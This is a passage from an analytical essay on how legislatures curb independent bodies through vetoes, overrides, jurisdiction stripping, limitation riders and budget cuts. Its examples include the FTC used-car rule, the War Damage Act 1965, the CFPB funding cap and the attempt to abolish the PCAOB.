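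It is less clear whether the veto changed other rules. GAO's *Impact Of Congressional Review On Federal Trade Commission Decisionmaking And Rulemaking Processes* (1982) examined seven proceedings and found nothing in the agency's records to suggest that it had. Two commissioners and some staff thought the veto might have influenced the decision to drop optional inspections, but others disagreed. One commissioner admitted opposing the start of a rulemaking because Congress might retaliate in some form. Agencies have little reason to record such motives, so the lack of written evidence is only weak evidence that the veto had no effect.

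Consumer groups challenged the veto in court. In October 1982 a federal appeals court ruled 8–0 that it violated the separation of powers, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Appeals court overrides Congress' used car veto* (1982) reported. On 23 June 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case about a one-chamber veto, that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. On 6 July the justices applied this requirement to the two-chamber used car veto and affirmed the appeals court's decision.

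This revived the used-car rule, but the dealers still got much of what they wanted. The FTC's new chairman, James Miller, opposed requiring dealers to disclose defects, and later that month the commission voted three to two to reconsider the rule. Commissioner David Clanton had supported the rule in 1981 but now voted to reopen it, arguing that the agency should not ignore Congress's overwhelming vote even if the veto was unconstitutional. The version that took effect in 1985 dropped the requirement that dealers disclose known defects.

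The funeral rule fared better. No senator introduced a resolution against it, and the review period ended in May 1983, although the House had voted to stop the rule by about two to one in 1979. Pertschuk credited the simplicity of price lists, support from elderly people, and the lack of support for funeral directors from other businesses, none of which the children's proposal had.

### Had the FTC been independent?

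Many members of Congress described the FTC as a runaway agency that had ignored them for years. Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, argued that the FTC had followed its overseers in Congress throughout, and got into trouble when those overseers changed.

The leading members of the Senate subcommittee responsible for consumer affairs had held hearings on many of the subjects that the FTC later took up. As late as 1977, members of Congress were complaining that the agency worked too slowly. After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from 14 members to six, only two of whom had served on it the year before.

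The study measured senators' preferences using scores from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that rates legislators by their votes. These scores correctly predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a summary Weingast and Moran published in 1982, reports that the subcommittee's average ADA score fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38.

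Weingast and Moran then tested whether the FTC's choice of cases had followed the subcommittee's preferences from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under older laws on textile labelling and price discrimination. They concluded that Congress had substantial and regular influence even though it seldom held hearings, because the threat of punishment was usually enough.

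The result fits the history of several rules, but it does not prove that the subcommittee was in control. The data stop before the confrontation began, and they cover individual cases, while Congress was mostly angry about industry-wide rules. Public enthusiasm for consumer protection could also have moved senators and commissioners in the same direction. Most of the new members had arrived by 1977, when the subcommittee's average was still 57, so the turnover after the 1976 election cannot alone explain the later fall.

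Events in the House are even harder to fit into the theory. Pertschuk describes the House commerce committee as unusually friendly to consumer groups, and the chairman of its consumer subcommittee defended the FTC. But a friendly subcommittee could not protect the agency once most members had turned against it, and the House passed its bill by five to one.

Muris (1986), in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission*, disputed the extent of congressional control and attributed more of the agency's conduct to its own choices. Weingast and Moran (1986), in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice*, defended their study in the same issue of the journal. As Muris's earlier article explains, Congress had told the FTC to prevent "unfair or deceptive" practices without defining them, which left the agency to decide what to regulate and how. Muris thought it had often decided badly, relying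 on anecdotes and vague legal theories. For example, a $65,000 survey undercut the FTC's belief that funeral directors refused to discuss prices by telephone, but the agency went ahead without asking for comment on the findings.

The used-car rule supports both sides. In the 1975 Act, Congress ordered a rule on used-car warranties, but the FTC's staff added compulsory inspections. A House committee reported in 1979 that Congress had never meant to authorise inspections. The committee had an obvious motive to disown an unpopular idea, but the order did concern warranties. The proposal on children's advertising seems to have come more from Pertschuk and from petitions by parents, teachers and dentists than from any instruction from Congress.

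Backlash shows that an agency and the current legislature disagreed, but it is poor evidence that the agency was independent, because the agency may have been carrying out the wishes of an earlier legislature. Even on Weingast and Moran's account, the FTC had some independence for a time, because it continued its proceedings after the subcommittee's views had changed. Pertschuk concluded from the experience that there is "no such thing as an independent agency". If he is right, an agency that never provokes backlash may be doing what the legislature wants.

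## Overturning a ruling and removing jurisdiction

Jurisdiction stripping sounds more drastic than an override, but against courts it has often achieved less.

### The War Damage Act

In 1942, as Japanese troops advanced through Burma, British commanders destroyed oil installations to keep them from the enemy, including some that belonged to the Burmah Oil Company. After the war the British government gave British firms in Burma about £10 million to help them rebuild, and Burmah Oil received more than £4.5 million of it. The company wanted full compensation, and in 1961 it sued the Crown in Scotland, where it had 20 years to bring such a claim.

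A government solicitor then wrote to the company that its claim would probably fail and that, if it succeeded, the government would introduce a law to defeat it. A minister later read the letter to Parliament, according to Hansard (1965), the official record of debates. Burmah Oil went ahead with its claim despite the letter. In 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three votes to two that the Crown owed compensation for property it had destroyed to keep it from an enemy, but not for damage done in battle.

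The judges had decided only a preliminary point of law, so no court had yet awarded the company any money. But the Burmah Oil group was claiming more than £31 million before interest, and eight other companies were claiming another £8 million. With compound interest the total was nearly £160 million, according to the minister's opening speech in Hansard's *War Damage Bill*.

A Labour government took office later in 1964 and carried out its Conservative predecessor's threat. The *War Damage Act 1965* abolished the right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully destroys in war, "whether before or after the passing of this Act". The bill also required the courts to dismiss the 12 pending claims.

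Few members of either chamber defended the judges' distinction between battle damage and other destruction. Members fought over whether the new law should apply retroactively. Peers amended the bill to cover only future wars. Lord McNair, an international lawyer, feared that foreign governments would cite the original version when confiscating British property. Field Marshal Slim, who had commanded British forces in Burma, objected to Parliament overriding the courts.

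Niall MacDermot, the minister in charge, asked the Commons to reject the amendments. As Hansard (1965) reports, he accepted that the judges had stated the law correctly but thought the law itself unjust. He argued that nobody had blown up an oil well expecting to be paid for it, so changing the law afterwards upset no one's plans. Millions of other people had received only limited help for their wartime losses. He also cited earlier retrospective laws, including one from 1954 that let the Post Office keep £17.5 million in licence fees it had collected without legal authority. The final Act kept the words the peers had tried to remove.

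The War Damage Act was partly a correction and partly backlash. It set a general rule for all future wars and left the courts' other powers intact, but it also rescued the losing party, the government. The think tank Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams* defends the Act as an example of a power central to the British constitution, and argues that Parliament could not reverse such judgments without legislating retrospectively. That is true of claims people have already brought, but the peers' amendments show that Parliament could have changed the rule only for later wars and let the 12 companies continue their claims.

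Burmah Oil was the kind of small, well-organised interest that usually does well against the public. It lost because the Treasury, which would have had to pay the compensation, was just as well organised and could draft legislation. The government also faced fewer people and institutions able to block it than an American president would. It had a majority in the Commons, the House of Lords could delay most bills but not stop them, and the Conservatives, then in opposition, had made the original threat to legislate.

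### The saccharin moratorium

Congress has also overridden a ruling before it took effect. In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats that ate very large amounts of it. The agency had little choice, because the Delaney Clause, a 1958 law, forbids it to approve a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose.

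Diabetics and dieters complained to Congress in large numbers. Consumers rarely organise against a ruling, but this one would have taken away a product they used every day. Makers of diet foods also paid for advertisements against the ban.

The Saccharin Study and Labeling Act, which President Carter signed that November, stopped the FDA from imposing the ban for 18 months and required a warning label and more research. Legislators could do this without deciding whether saccharin was safe or weakening the Delaney Clause, a popular law against cancer-causing additives, which stayed in force for everything else.

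Congress renewed the moratorium several times, and the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. Congress dropped the warning label in 2000, after scientists had concluded that the rats' tumours came from a process that does not occur in humans. The FDA had not overreached in 1977, because it was applying a law that Congress wrote. The moratorium was therefore backlash, though it also seems to have been the better policy.

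### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 made it easier for Congress to overturn rules written by federal agencies, including independent ones. It works as follows:

1. The agency sends each new rule to both chambers and to Congress's auditors. A major rule, such as one that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, normally cannot take effect for at least 60 days.
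2. Members of Congress have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution of disapproval. The Act fixes its wording, so members can reject the whole rule but cannot amend it.
3. If a Senate committee has not acted within 20 days, 30 senators can force the resolution out of the committee. Debate on the Senate floor lasts at most ten hours, and a simple majority is enough. The House follows its ordinary procedure.
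4. The president signs or vetoes the resolution, as with any bill.
5. If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no effect, even for the time it was in force. The agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form, or write a new rule that is substantially the same, unless a later law specifically allows it.

The ten-hour limit rules out a filibuster, as it did for the veto that Congress used against the FTC's used-car rule. Unlike that veto, a resolution under the 1996 Act must go to the president.

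Presidents usually protect rules made by their own appointees. Barack Obama vetoed all five resolutions that reached him. The Act therefore matters most when a new president takes office. If an agency finishes a rule near the end of a session of Congress, the next session gets a new review period, and by then the president may be willing to sign a resolution overturning the rule.

The first rule overturned this way was the ergonomics rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The Labor Department had begun work on ergonomics in 1990, and OSHA issued the rule in November 2000, a week after the presidential election. It required employers to fix jobs that injured workers' muscles, joints or nerves through heavy lifting or repeated movements. Workers whom such an injury kept from working would get 90% of their pay for up to 90 days.

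OSHA estimated that the rule would cost employers $4.5 billion a year and bring benefits worth $9.1 billion. Business groups put the cost at $100 billion a year or more, which would far exceed those benefits. Congress could only accept or reject the rule, so it did not have to settle which estimate was closer.

The Senate voted 56 to 44 to reject the OSHA rule on 6 March 2001. The House followed the next day by 223 to 206, and President George W. Bush signed the resolution on 20 March. Six Democrats had joined all 50 Republican senators, but under the ordinary procedure 56 votes would not have ended a filibuster. Opponents would probably have had to rely on the courts, or on OSHA repealing the rule itself, which can take years.

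The ban on similar rules may have mattered as much as the repeal. The Act does not define "substantially the same", and it restricts judicial review, so OSHA could not reliably tell how different a new rule would need to be. It turned to voluntary guidelines and has not issued another general ergonomics rule.

In 2017 Congress overturned a rule by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, requiring oil, gas and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. But it left in place the 2010 law that had ordered the SEC to write such a rule, so the SEC had to write another one that complied with the ban. It adopted a weaker version in 2020.

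Congress used the Act only once in its first 20 years, and then 16 times in 2017 and 2018. One of the rules it overturned came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose director could then be removed only for cause. The rule would have stopped banks from using arbitration clauses to prevent customers from suing as a group. The director's protection from removal did not stop Congress from overturning the rule while he was still in office. The Senate vote was 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

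A resolution under the Act falls somewhere between an override and jurisdiction stripping. It reverses one rule but also removes some of the agency's authority, and exactly how much is unclear.

### Removing cases from the courts

The US Constitution lets Congress make exceptions to the Supreme Court's power to hear appeals, and Congress also decides which cases the lower federal courts can hear. Congress made its most famous exception after the Civil War, when the army was governing much of the defeated South under a programme called Reconstruction.

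The army had arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaperman who had attacked the occupation in print, and planned to try him before a military commission. He challenged his detention under an 1867 law that Congress had passed largely to protect freed slaves. The Supreme Court heard his case in March 1868. Many in Congress feared that the justices would use the case to declare Reconstruction unconstitutional, so Congress repealed the part of the law that had allowed his appeal. In *Ex parte McCardle* (1869), the Court accepted that it had lost jurisdiction and refused to examine Congress's motives.

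The justices also hinted that prisoners could still bring cases to them under an older law, and they confirmed this six months later in *Ex parte Yerger*. *The False Promise of Jurisdiction Stripping* (Epps and Trammell, 2023) therefore describes the repeal as a delay of about a year and a half. The delay was useful because, before it ended, the states had ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, Ulysses Grant had won the presidency, and most of the former Confederate states had rejoined the Union on Congress's terms.

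*United States v. Klein* (1872) limited Congress's power to remove jurisdiction from the courts. During the Civil War, the government had seized and sold cotton in the South, and owners who had not helped the rebellion could claim the proceeds. The Supreme Court held that a presidential pardon was as good as proof of loyalty. Congress responded with a law that treated a pardon as proof of disloyalty and ordered courts to dismiss the claim for lack of jurisdiction whenever an owner relied on one. The Court struck down the law, reasoning that Congress could have abolished appeals for a whole class of cases but could not give courts jurisdiction and then withdraw it whenever the government was about to lose. The Court also found that the law infringed the president's pardon power by trying to change the effect of a pardon.

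Later decisions left little of this limit. Courts do not appear to have struck down any other jurisdiction law under *Klein*'s exact rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power over Court Decisions* (2024). Its survey of the cases shows how far Congress can now go:

| Case | What Congress did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992) | Wrote new logging rules and named the pending lawsuits they would satisfy | Upheld, because Congress had changed the law |
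| *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) | Told courts to reopen securities-fraud suits they had finally dismissed | Struck down |
| *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016) | Made specific Iranian assets available to the plaintiffs in one named case | Upheld |
| *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018) | Ordered courts to dismiss any suit about one piece of land | Upheld, without a majority for any one reason |

The justices agree that Congress may not pass a law that reads "In Smith v. Jones, Smith wins", but they disagree about how close to that a law can come. In *Patchak*, four justices thought that Congress had changed the law by removing jurisdiction over suits about the land. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three dissenters, saw no real difference between telling a court that it has no jurisdiction over Jones's suit and telling it that Smith wins.

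*Plaut* is a firmer limit because it protects final judgments. It would not have helped a company in Burmah Oil's position, which had won a point of law but was still waiting for a judgment on its claim.

In 1958, Congress came closer than at any other time to stripping the modern Supreme Court of jurisdiction because of a political dispute. The Court had ruled against the government in a series of cases about suspected Communists. Senator William Jenner proposed to remove its jurisdiction over five subjects: the powers of congressional committees, the dismissal of federal employees as security risks, state laws against subversion, school rules about subversive teachers, and admission to the legal profession. To win more votes, Senator John Marshall Butler rewrote the bill to remove jurisdiction only over admission to the profession and replaced much of the rest with provisions overriding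 particular decisions. The Senate shelved the Jenner-Butler bill by 49 votes to 41.

Butler's changes also made practical sense, because if Congress had only removed the Supreme Court's jurisdiction, lower courts might have kept applying the decisions that Jenner disliked.

### Public confidence and court workload

Congress strips jurisdiction far more often than these well-known cases suggest. The political scientist Dawn Chutkow found 248 laws that did so between 1943 and 2004. She and later researchers concluded that Congress passed more of them when the courts were busy, and that ideological disagreement with the Supreme Court made little difference.

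Ura and Wohlfarth (2021), in *Greater public confidence in the US Supreme Court predicts more jurisdiction stripping*, extended the count to 2014 and tested whether public opinion mattered too. They expected a popular Court to be safer, because voters might punish legislators who attacked it. For each year from 1973, they compared the number of stripping laws with the share of Americans who told the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, that they had "a great deal of confidence" in the people running the Court. Their statistical model, designed for counts of events, controlled for confidence in Congress, the courts' workload, the ideological distance between Congress and the Court, and the number of laws Congress passed.

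Contrary to what they had expected, they found that Congress passed more laws stripping jurisdiction when the public had more confidence in the Court. In an average year, 33% of Americans expressed great confidence in it. In their model, a rise of 3.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) goes with over a third more of these laws, and moving from the lowest confidence on record to the highest raises the predicted number from about two a year to ten. Congress also passed more of these laws when the public had less confidence in Congress itself.

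The results partly supported the workload explanation. The number of suits per judge predicted jurisdiction stripping, but the yearly change in the number of civil suits against the government did not. Moving from the lightest load to the heaviest added about six stripping laws a year. Confidence in the Court still had an effect after controlling for workload, so workload alone does not explain the pattern. Ideological distance again had no clear effect.

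Ura and Wohlfarth suggest that an unpopular Congress may limit a popular Court's power through clauses that few voters will notice, rather than fight it openly. One of their examples is a provision in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, that shielded certain changes to Medicare spending from judicial review. Congress passed fewer jurisdiction-stripping laws in years when its members introduced more court-curbing bills, which fits the idea that open attacks and quiet restrictions are substitutes.

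They present this as speculation, and the data cannot support a much stronger claim. The full model covers only 39 years, and the survey omitted the question in nearly a third of the years studied, so the researchers estimated those values from the years on either side. The count also does not separate laws passed in anger at a ruling from laws that spare judges routine disputes or keep a new programme out of court, and many of the laws counted probably weren't backlash. The study is better evidence that jurisdiction stripping is common and often inconspicuous than that public support for a court provokes it.

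### Whether stripping works

Epps and Trammell assume that Congress has broad power over jurisdiction, but argue that it can rarely use jurisdiction stripping to get its way for long against a hostile court.

In many cases the dispute would move to another court. After the Supreme Court ruled against official prayers in public schools in the 1960s, some members of Congress wanted to bar all federal courts from hearing such cases. State courts would then have had the last word. Some might have allowed school prayer, but others might have followed the Supreme Court's decisions or imposed stricter limits. The Supreme Court would also have lost the chance to overrule its own decisions. Legal scholars disagree about whether those decisions would still bind state judges, and Epps and Trammell disagree with each other on this question.

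Judges can also avoid the effect of a law that removes their jurisdiction. In 2005 Congress tried to stop federal courts from hearing petitions by prisoners at the American military prison in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. The Supreme Court read the law as not covering cases already under way. Congress passed a clearer law in 2006, and in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) the Court held it unconstitutional. Epps and Trammell find no case in which the Court gave up its power to review a constitutional question without either answering the question or pointing to another way it could do so.

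Congress often also needs the courts to cooperate. Suppose it created a national right to abortion and barred the Supreme Court from deciding whether that law was constitutional. If a state court ignored the law and convicted a patient, the Supreme Court could not easily reverse the conviction. Justices who thought the law unconstitutional would be unlikely to enforce it just because Congress had told them not to consider the question.

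Epps and Trammell admit that some laws of this kind succeeded, and explain the successes as delay or a change of forum:

- The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 stopped lower federal courts from issuing most injunctions against strikes. A temporary order could break a strike within days, long before any appeal. Unions used the time to organise, and by the time the Supreme Court considered the law, in 1938, the precedent that threatened it was already weak.
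- The Tax Injunction Act of 1937 largely stopped federal district courts from blocking state taxes. Companies had to pay first and sue afterwards, which protected the states' income while leaving the Supreme Court the final word.
- A 1942 law sent challenges to wartime price controls to a special court that could not suspend a price while it considered the case. It overturned only 30 of nearly 400 decisions by the price administrator.

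These examples weaken the argument somewhat. The sponsors of the Norris-LaGuardia Act wanted to stop judges from breaking strikes, and they largely succeeded. Calling this an indirect benefit makes sense only if the aim of jurisdiction stripping is to keep courts out forever. A company that needs two years without interference to finish a project may want only a two-year delay.

The Mountain Valley Pipeline, a gas pipeline from West Virginia to Virginia, is a harder case for Epps and Trammell. A federal appeals court had repeatedly cancelled its permits. In 2023 Congress approved all the necessary permits and barred courts from reviewing them. The appeals court then dismissed the remaining challenges. Epps and Trammell consider the bar on review superfluous, because Congress had already changed the law that the challengers relied on. They may be right, but the judges relied on both provisions,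 so the case cannot show which one was needed.

Their argument is strongest when a court is enforcing the Constitution, because Congress cannot override such a ruling with an ordinary law. It is weaker for the routine laws Chutkow counted. Many of those concern decisions Congress could have made itself, so judges have less reason to resist.

Agencies have even less protection against losing jurisdiction. A court can decide whether a limit on its own jurisdiction is valid, but an agency has only the authority that a statute gives it. When Congress stopped the FTC from regulating children's advertising as unfair, the commission had no constitutional power of its own to reverse that. International courts can be similarly vulnerable. In southern Africa, member governments ended individuals' right to bring cases before the SADC Tribunal.

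After an agency loses jurisdiction over a dispute with a company, a state attorney general may still sue the company under state law, or its customers may sue it themselves. A legislature that wants to free the company from oversight altogether has to block those lawsuits too, which is one use of preemption.

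## Cutting the budget or abolishing the body

A legislature can stop a body from using its legal powers, without changing those powers, by taking away the money that pays its staff. How easily it can do so depends mainly on where the money comes from.

### Four sources of money

| Source | Example | If legislators do nothing | How they can reach the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | FTC, CAISI | The money stops | Vote for less, attach a limitation rider, or let the funding lapse |
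| Share set by a formula | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders | The money continues | Change the formula or take the reserves |
| Fees on an industry | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors | The money continues | Abolish the fee or require yearly permission to spend it |
| Endowment | Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about social media posts | The money continues until it runs out | Tax the endowment |

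A body that depends on annual appropriations can lose its money if the legislature simply fails to act, as happened to the FTC in 1980. If a formula or a fee funds the body, stopping the money takes a new law, which any veto player who supports the body can block. But once a cut has passed, restoring the money also takes a new law, and a veto player who opposes the body can block that.

Fees protect a body from budget cuts only if it can spend them without the legislature's approval. The SEC collects fees on share trades, but it can spend only what Congress appropriates each year.

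An endowment is harder for a legislature to take away because the donor has already handed over the money, but it has to be very large. A body that spends 4% of its endowment a year needs an endowment 25 times its annual budget. At that rate the PCAOB, with a budget of about $350 million, would need about $8.75 billion. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 and had to add more in 2022, so the board still depends on the company it judges. Legislatures can also tax endowments. In 2025 Congress raised the tax on the investment income of the richest private universities from 1.4% to as much as 8%.

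### Limitation riders

House and Senate rules generally forbid spending bills to change other laws, but they allow limitation riders because Congress may authorise an activity without having to pay for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (2016). A rider usually begins with words such as "none of the funds" and bars an agency from spending the bill's money on a particular activity. The agency keeps its legal authority to carry out the activity, but its staff cannot use that authority during paid working hours.

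A president can stop a rider only by vetoing the whole spending bill. But the rider expires with the spending law, normally after one year, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

In 1999 the EPA proposed to charge pesticide makers more for setting safe residue levels on food. Congress passed a rider forbidding the agency to spend money on finishing the rule, and renewed it every year through fiscal 2004. The riders blocked the rule until Congress agreed on a replacement, a law that made the EPA adopt a list of fees Congress had written itself.

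The political scientist Jason MacDonald has done the most detailed work on how often Congress uses limitation riders. In *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (2010), he argued that riders give congressional majorities more control over agencies than scholars had recognised. Congress passed more of them under divided government, when the president's party did not control both chambers.

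In *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, MacDonald (2013) studied how long riders last. He searched every appropriations law from 1989 to 2009, except the one for Congress's own budget, and found 105 distinct riders that stopped agencies from issuing or carrying out regulations. Congress used the Congressional Review Act only once over the same period.

The average rider lasted 4.88 years, but half lasted two years or less. Some were still in force when the study ended, so the true average is higher. By these figures, fewer than 25 were in force in a typical year, while agencies issue thousands of rules a year. Riders against regulations are therefore uncommon, although the count leaves out riders that blocked other things, such as individual enforcement cases.

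When one party took control of both Congress and the presidency, riders that had begun under divided government became 40% to 72% more likely to disappear, depending on the statistical model. This fits MacDonald's explanation that Congress uses riders when it cannot rely on the president to restrain an agency. There is weaker evidence that riders last longer while divided government continues, and it appears only after adjusting for other features of the rider.

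Riders against independent commissions were much less likely to lapse than those against ordinary departments. MacDonald puts the reduction at 83% to 89%, although the coefficients in the article imply about 78%, and the estimate is imprecise. This is probably because a new president sympathetic to Congress could order an ordinary department to drop a rule, but not an independent commission. That difference may shrink after *Slaughter*.

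A rider can achieve its purpose even if it is soon dropped. In 2001 an arbitration panel ruled that the United States had broken a trade agreement by keeping Mexican trucks off its roads, and the Bush administration prepared to admit them. The arbitrators had no budget for Congress to cut, but the department that had to carry out their ruling did, and the House voted to deny it the money to process applications. The rider never became law, because the administration accepted safety inspections and Congress provided $140 million for inspection stations. When the government tried to expand access in 2007, Congress passed a rider to block the expansion.

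### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that it would not have to ask for an appropriation each year. By its own count, the bureau had obtained more than $21 billion in refunds and other relief for consumers by early 2025. Payday lenders challenged its funding as unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in 2024, so opponents who wanted to cut the money needed Congress to change the law.

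The law capped the CFPB's funding for fiscal 2013 at $598 million, which was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses of $4.98 billion, and raised the cap each year in line with an index of employment costs. The bureau's director could request any amount up to the cap. By fiscal 2025 it had reached $823 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding* (2025).

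In 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the presidency but did not have the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, so they used reconciliation, which lets budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to any part of such a bill that does not affect the budget, or whose effect on it is "merely incidental" to a change in policy. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises whether the objection is valid, and the Senate needs 60 votes to waive the rule.

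The two chambers proposed different cuts:

| Version | Share of 2009 expenses | Cap for fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Law of 2010 | 12% | $823 million |
| House bill | 5% | $249 million |
| First Senate proposal | 0% | Nothing |
| Final law | 6.5% | $446 million |

The House bill also discarded the increases the index had produced since 2013. Had the bill kept them, its 5% would have come to about $343 million. The bill would have let the bureau keep only $12 million in reserve and would have sent the rest to the Treasury.

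Tim Scott, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted a cap of zero. The committee's summary of its proposals, *One Big Beautiful Bill*, described this as a decrease in the cap that would save $6.4 billion. The parliamentarian advised that the zero cap broke the Byrd rule, and Scott replaced it with a cap of 6.5%.

She did not publish her reasons. Scott suggested that she accepted the smaller cut because the bureau could still carry out its legal duties (Mogilnicki and Bartholomew, 2025, *What's Next For CFPB After 'Big Beautiful' Funding Cuts*). If so, a simple majority may halve an agency's funding but not eliminate it, and nobody knows how much more than half it may cut. The rule does not clearly prevent another cut in a later year.

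President Trump signed the bill on 4 July 2025. For the last full year before he returned to office, the effect of the new percentage is easy to calculate. Orrick's *Congress reduces CFPB's budget request cap following passage of reconciliation bill* (2025) gives the fiscal 2024 cap as $785.4 million:

$785.4 million × 6.5 ÷ 12 = $425.4 million

The cap would have fallen by $360 million, or 46%. The bureau had requested $729.4 million that year, $304 million more than the lower cap would have allowed.

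Senate Democrats had proposed an amendment to remove the cut to the bureau's funding. The amendment broke a different budget rule because it would have undone a saving, and they could not get the 60 votes needed to waive that rule, although the cut itself needed only a simple majority.

The lower cap made little immediate difference. The acting director, Russell Vought, had already told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for fiscal 2025. Directors had never had to request the maximum. A Trump appointee requested 57% of it in fiscal 2018, and a Biden appointee requested 93% in 2024. The cut mainly limits a future director who wants a more active bureau. Mogilnicki and Bartholomew note that a party holding both chambers and the presidency could restore the old cap through reconciliation, so the bureau's funding may now change with elections, which the formula was supposed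 to prevent.

A funding formula also works only if someone requests the money. In November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that the Federal Reserve could pay the CFPB only out of profits, and that the Fed had none. Vought used this opinion to justify requesting nothing. Three district courts rejected it between December 2025 and September 2026 (National Law Review, *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*, 2026). The third also held that Vought had violated the separation of powers by withholding money that Congress had made available. By then he had requested funds under court orders.

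In June, Berry (2026) reported in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* that an appeals court had also stopped the administration from dismissing nearly two-thirds of the bureau's staff. The courts were enforcing a funding law that Congress had not repealed. They could not have done the same for an agency whose appropriation had run out, and they did not protect the bureau from the cut Congress had made. In July 2026, Vought asked a House committee to further limit the bureau's money and authority, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. He has since left the post.

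### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

The same bill nearly abolished the PCAOB. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to write standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish misconduct. It is legally a private corporation, and most of its money comes from a fee paid by the auditors' clients (public companies and brokers) rather than by the auditors.

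The board is well protected from Congress's yearly budget decisions but not from the SEC, which must approve its budget, fee and standards. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the SEC has also been able to remove board members without cause.

In April 2025 a House committee approved a plan to end the fee and transfer the board's work to the SEC within a year of the bill becoming law. The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The Senate's version would also have barred the SEC from using its transaction fees to pay for the extra staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025). The SEC had set aside up to $100 million for the work, a quarter of what the board was spending.

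The 2025 proposal was only partly backlash. The board had recently imposed record fines and adopted stricter standards, and audit firms had complained about both. But no single ruling seems to have prompted the proposal. The first Trump administration had proposed the same merger in 2020, and the sponsors in 2025 presented it as a way to end duplication.

A group of academics and former board members argued in *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) that the merger did not belong in a budget bill. They pointed out that the board receives no money from Congress and that, under the 2002 law, its fees are not public money. Flook (2025) reports in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* that on 19 June the parliamentarian advised that the plan fell under the Byrd rule. Its supporters did not have the 60 votes needed to waive the rule,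 and the Senate dropped the plan.

The fee may have helped save the board by making abolition look less like a budget measure. But the protection came from Senate procedure, not from the board's design. The Senate can overrule its parliamentarian, and the majority leader dismissed one in 2001 after disputes over budget rulings.

Within a month, the SEC began to change the board by other means. On 15 July, SEC chairman Paul Atkins announced that the board's chair, Erica Williams, was leaving. Atkins said she had offered to resign (Ho, 2025, *SEC Chief Atkins Ousts Williams as PCAOB Chair Amid Regulatory Shift*), but Williams said he had asked her to. Earlier SEC chairs had replaced the board's leadership in 2017 and 2021, under presidents of both parties (Bloomberg Government, *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul*).

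In December 2025 the board, still under an acting chair, cut its budget from $399.7 million for 2025 to $362.1 million for 2026. It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%, and planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). These cuts are less severe than they look, because the board had been spending about 6% less than its 2025 budget, which had grown by some 40% since 2022. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

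The SEC named a permanent chair, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired auditor from EY, and three other new members only after the December vote, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Under its new leadership, the board has begun to weaken its earlier rulings. In June 2026 it proposed dropping some of its 2024 quality-control standards, including one requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. By August it was preparing to close the office that represented investors, according to Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. These changes give the board's opponents some of what they might have wanted from abolishing it, although the board still exists.

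Congress's budget laws can also limit the board's use of its fee income. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) records that the White House budget office applies the automatic spending cuts in a 2011 law to the PCAOB, even though its fees are not public money. For 2026 the board had to hold back 5.7% of its budget, or $20.6 million. That money becomes available to the board again the following year.

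### Bodies whose findings bound no one

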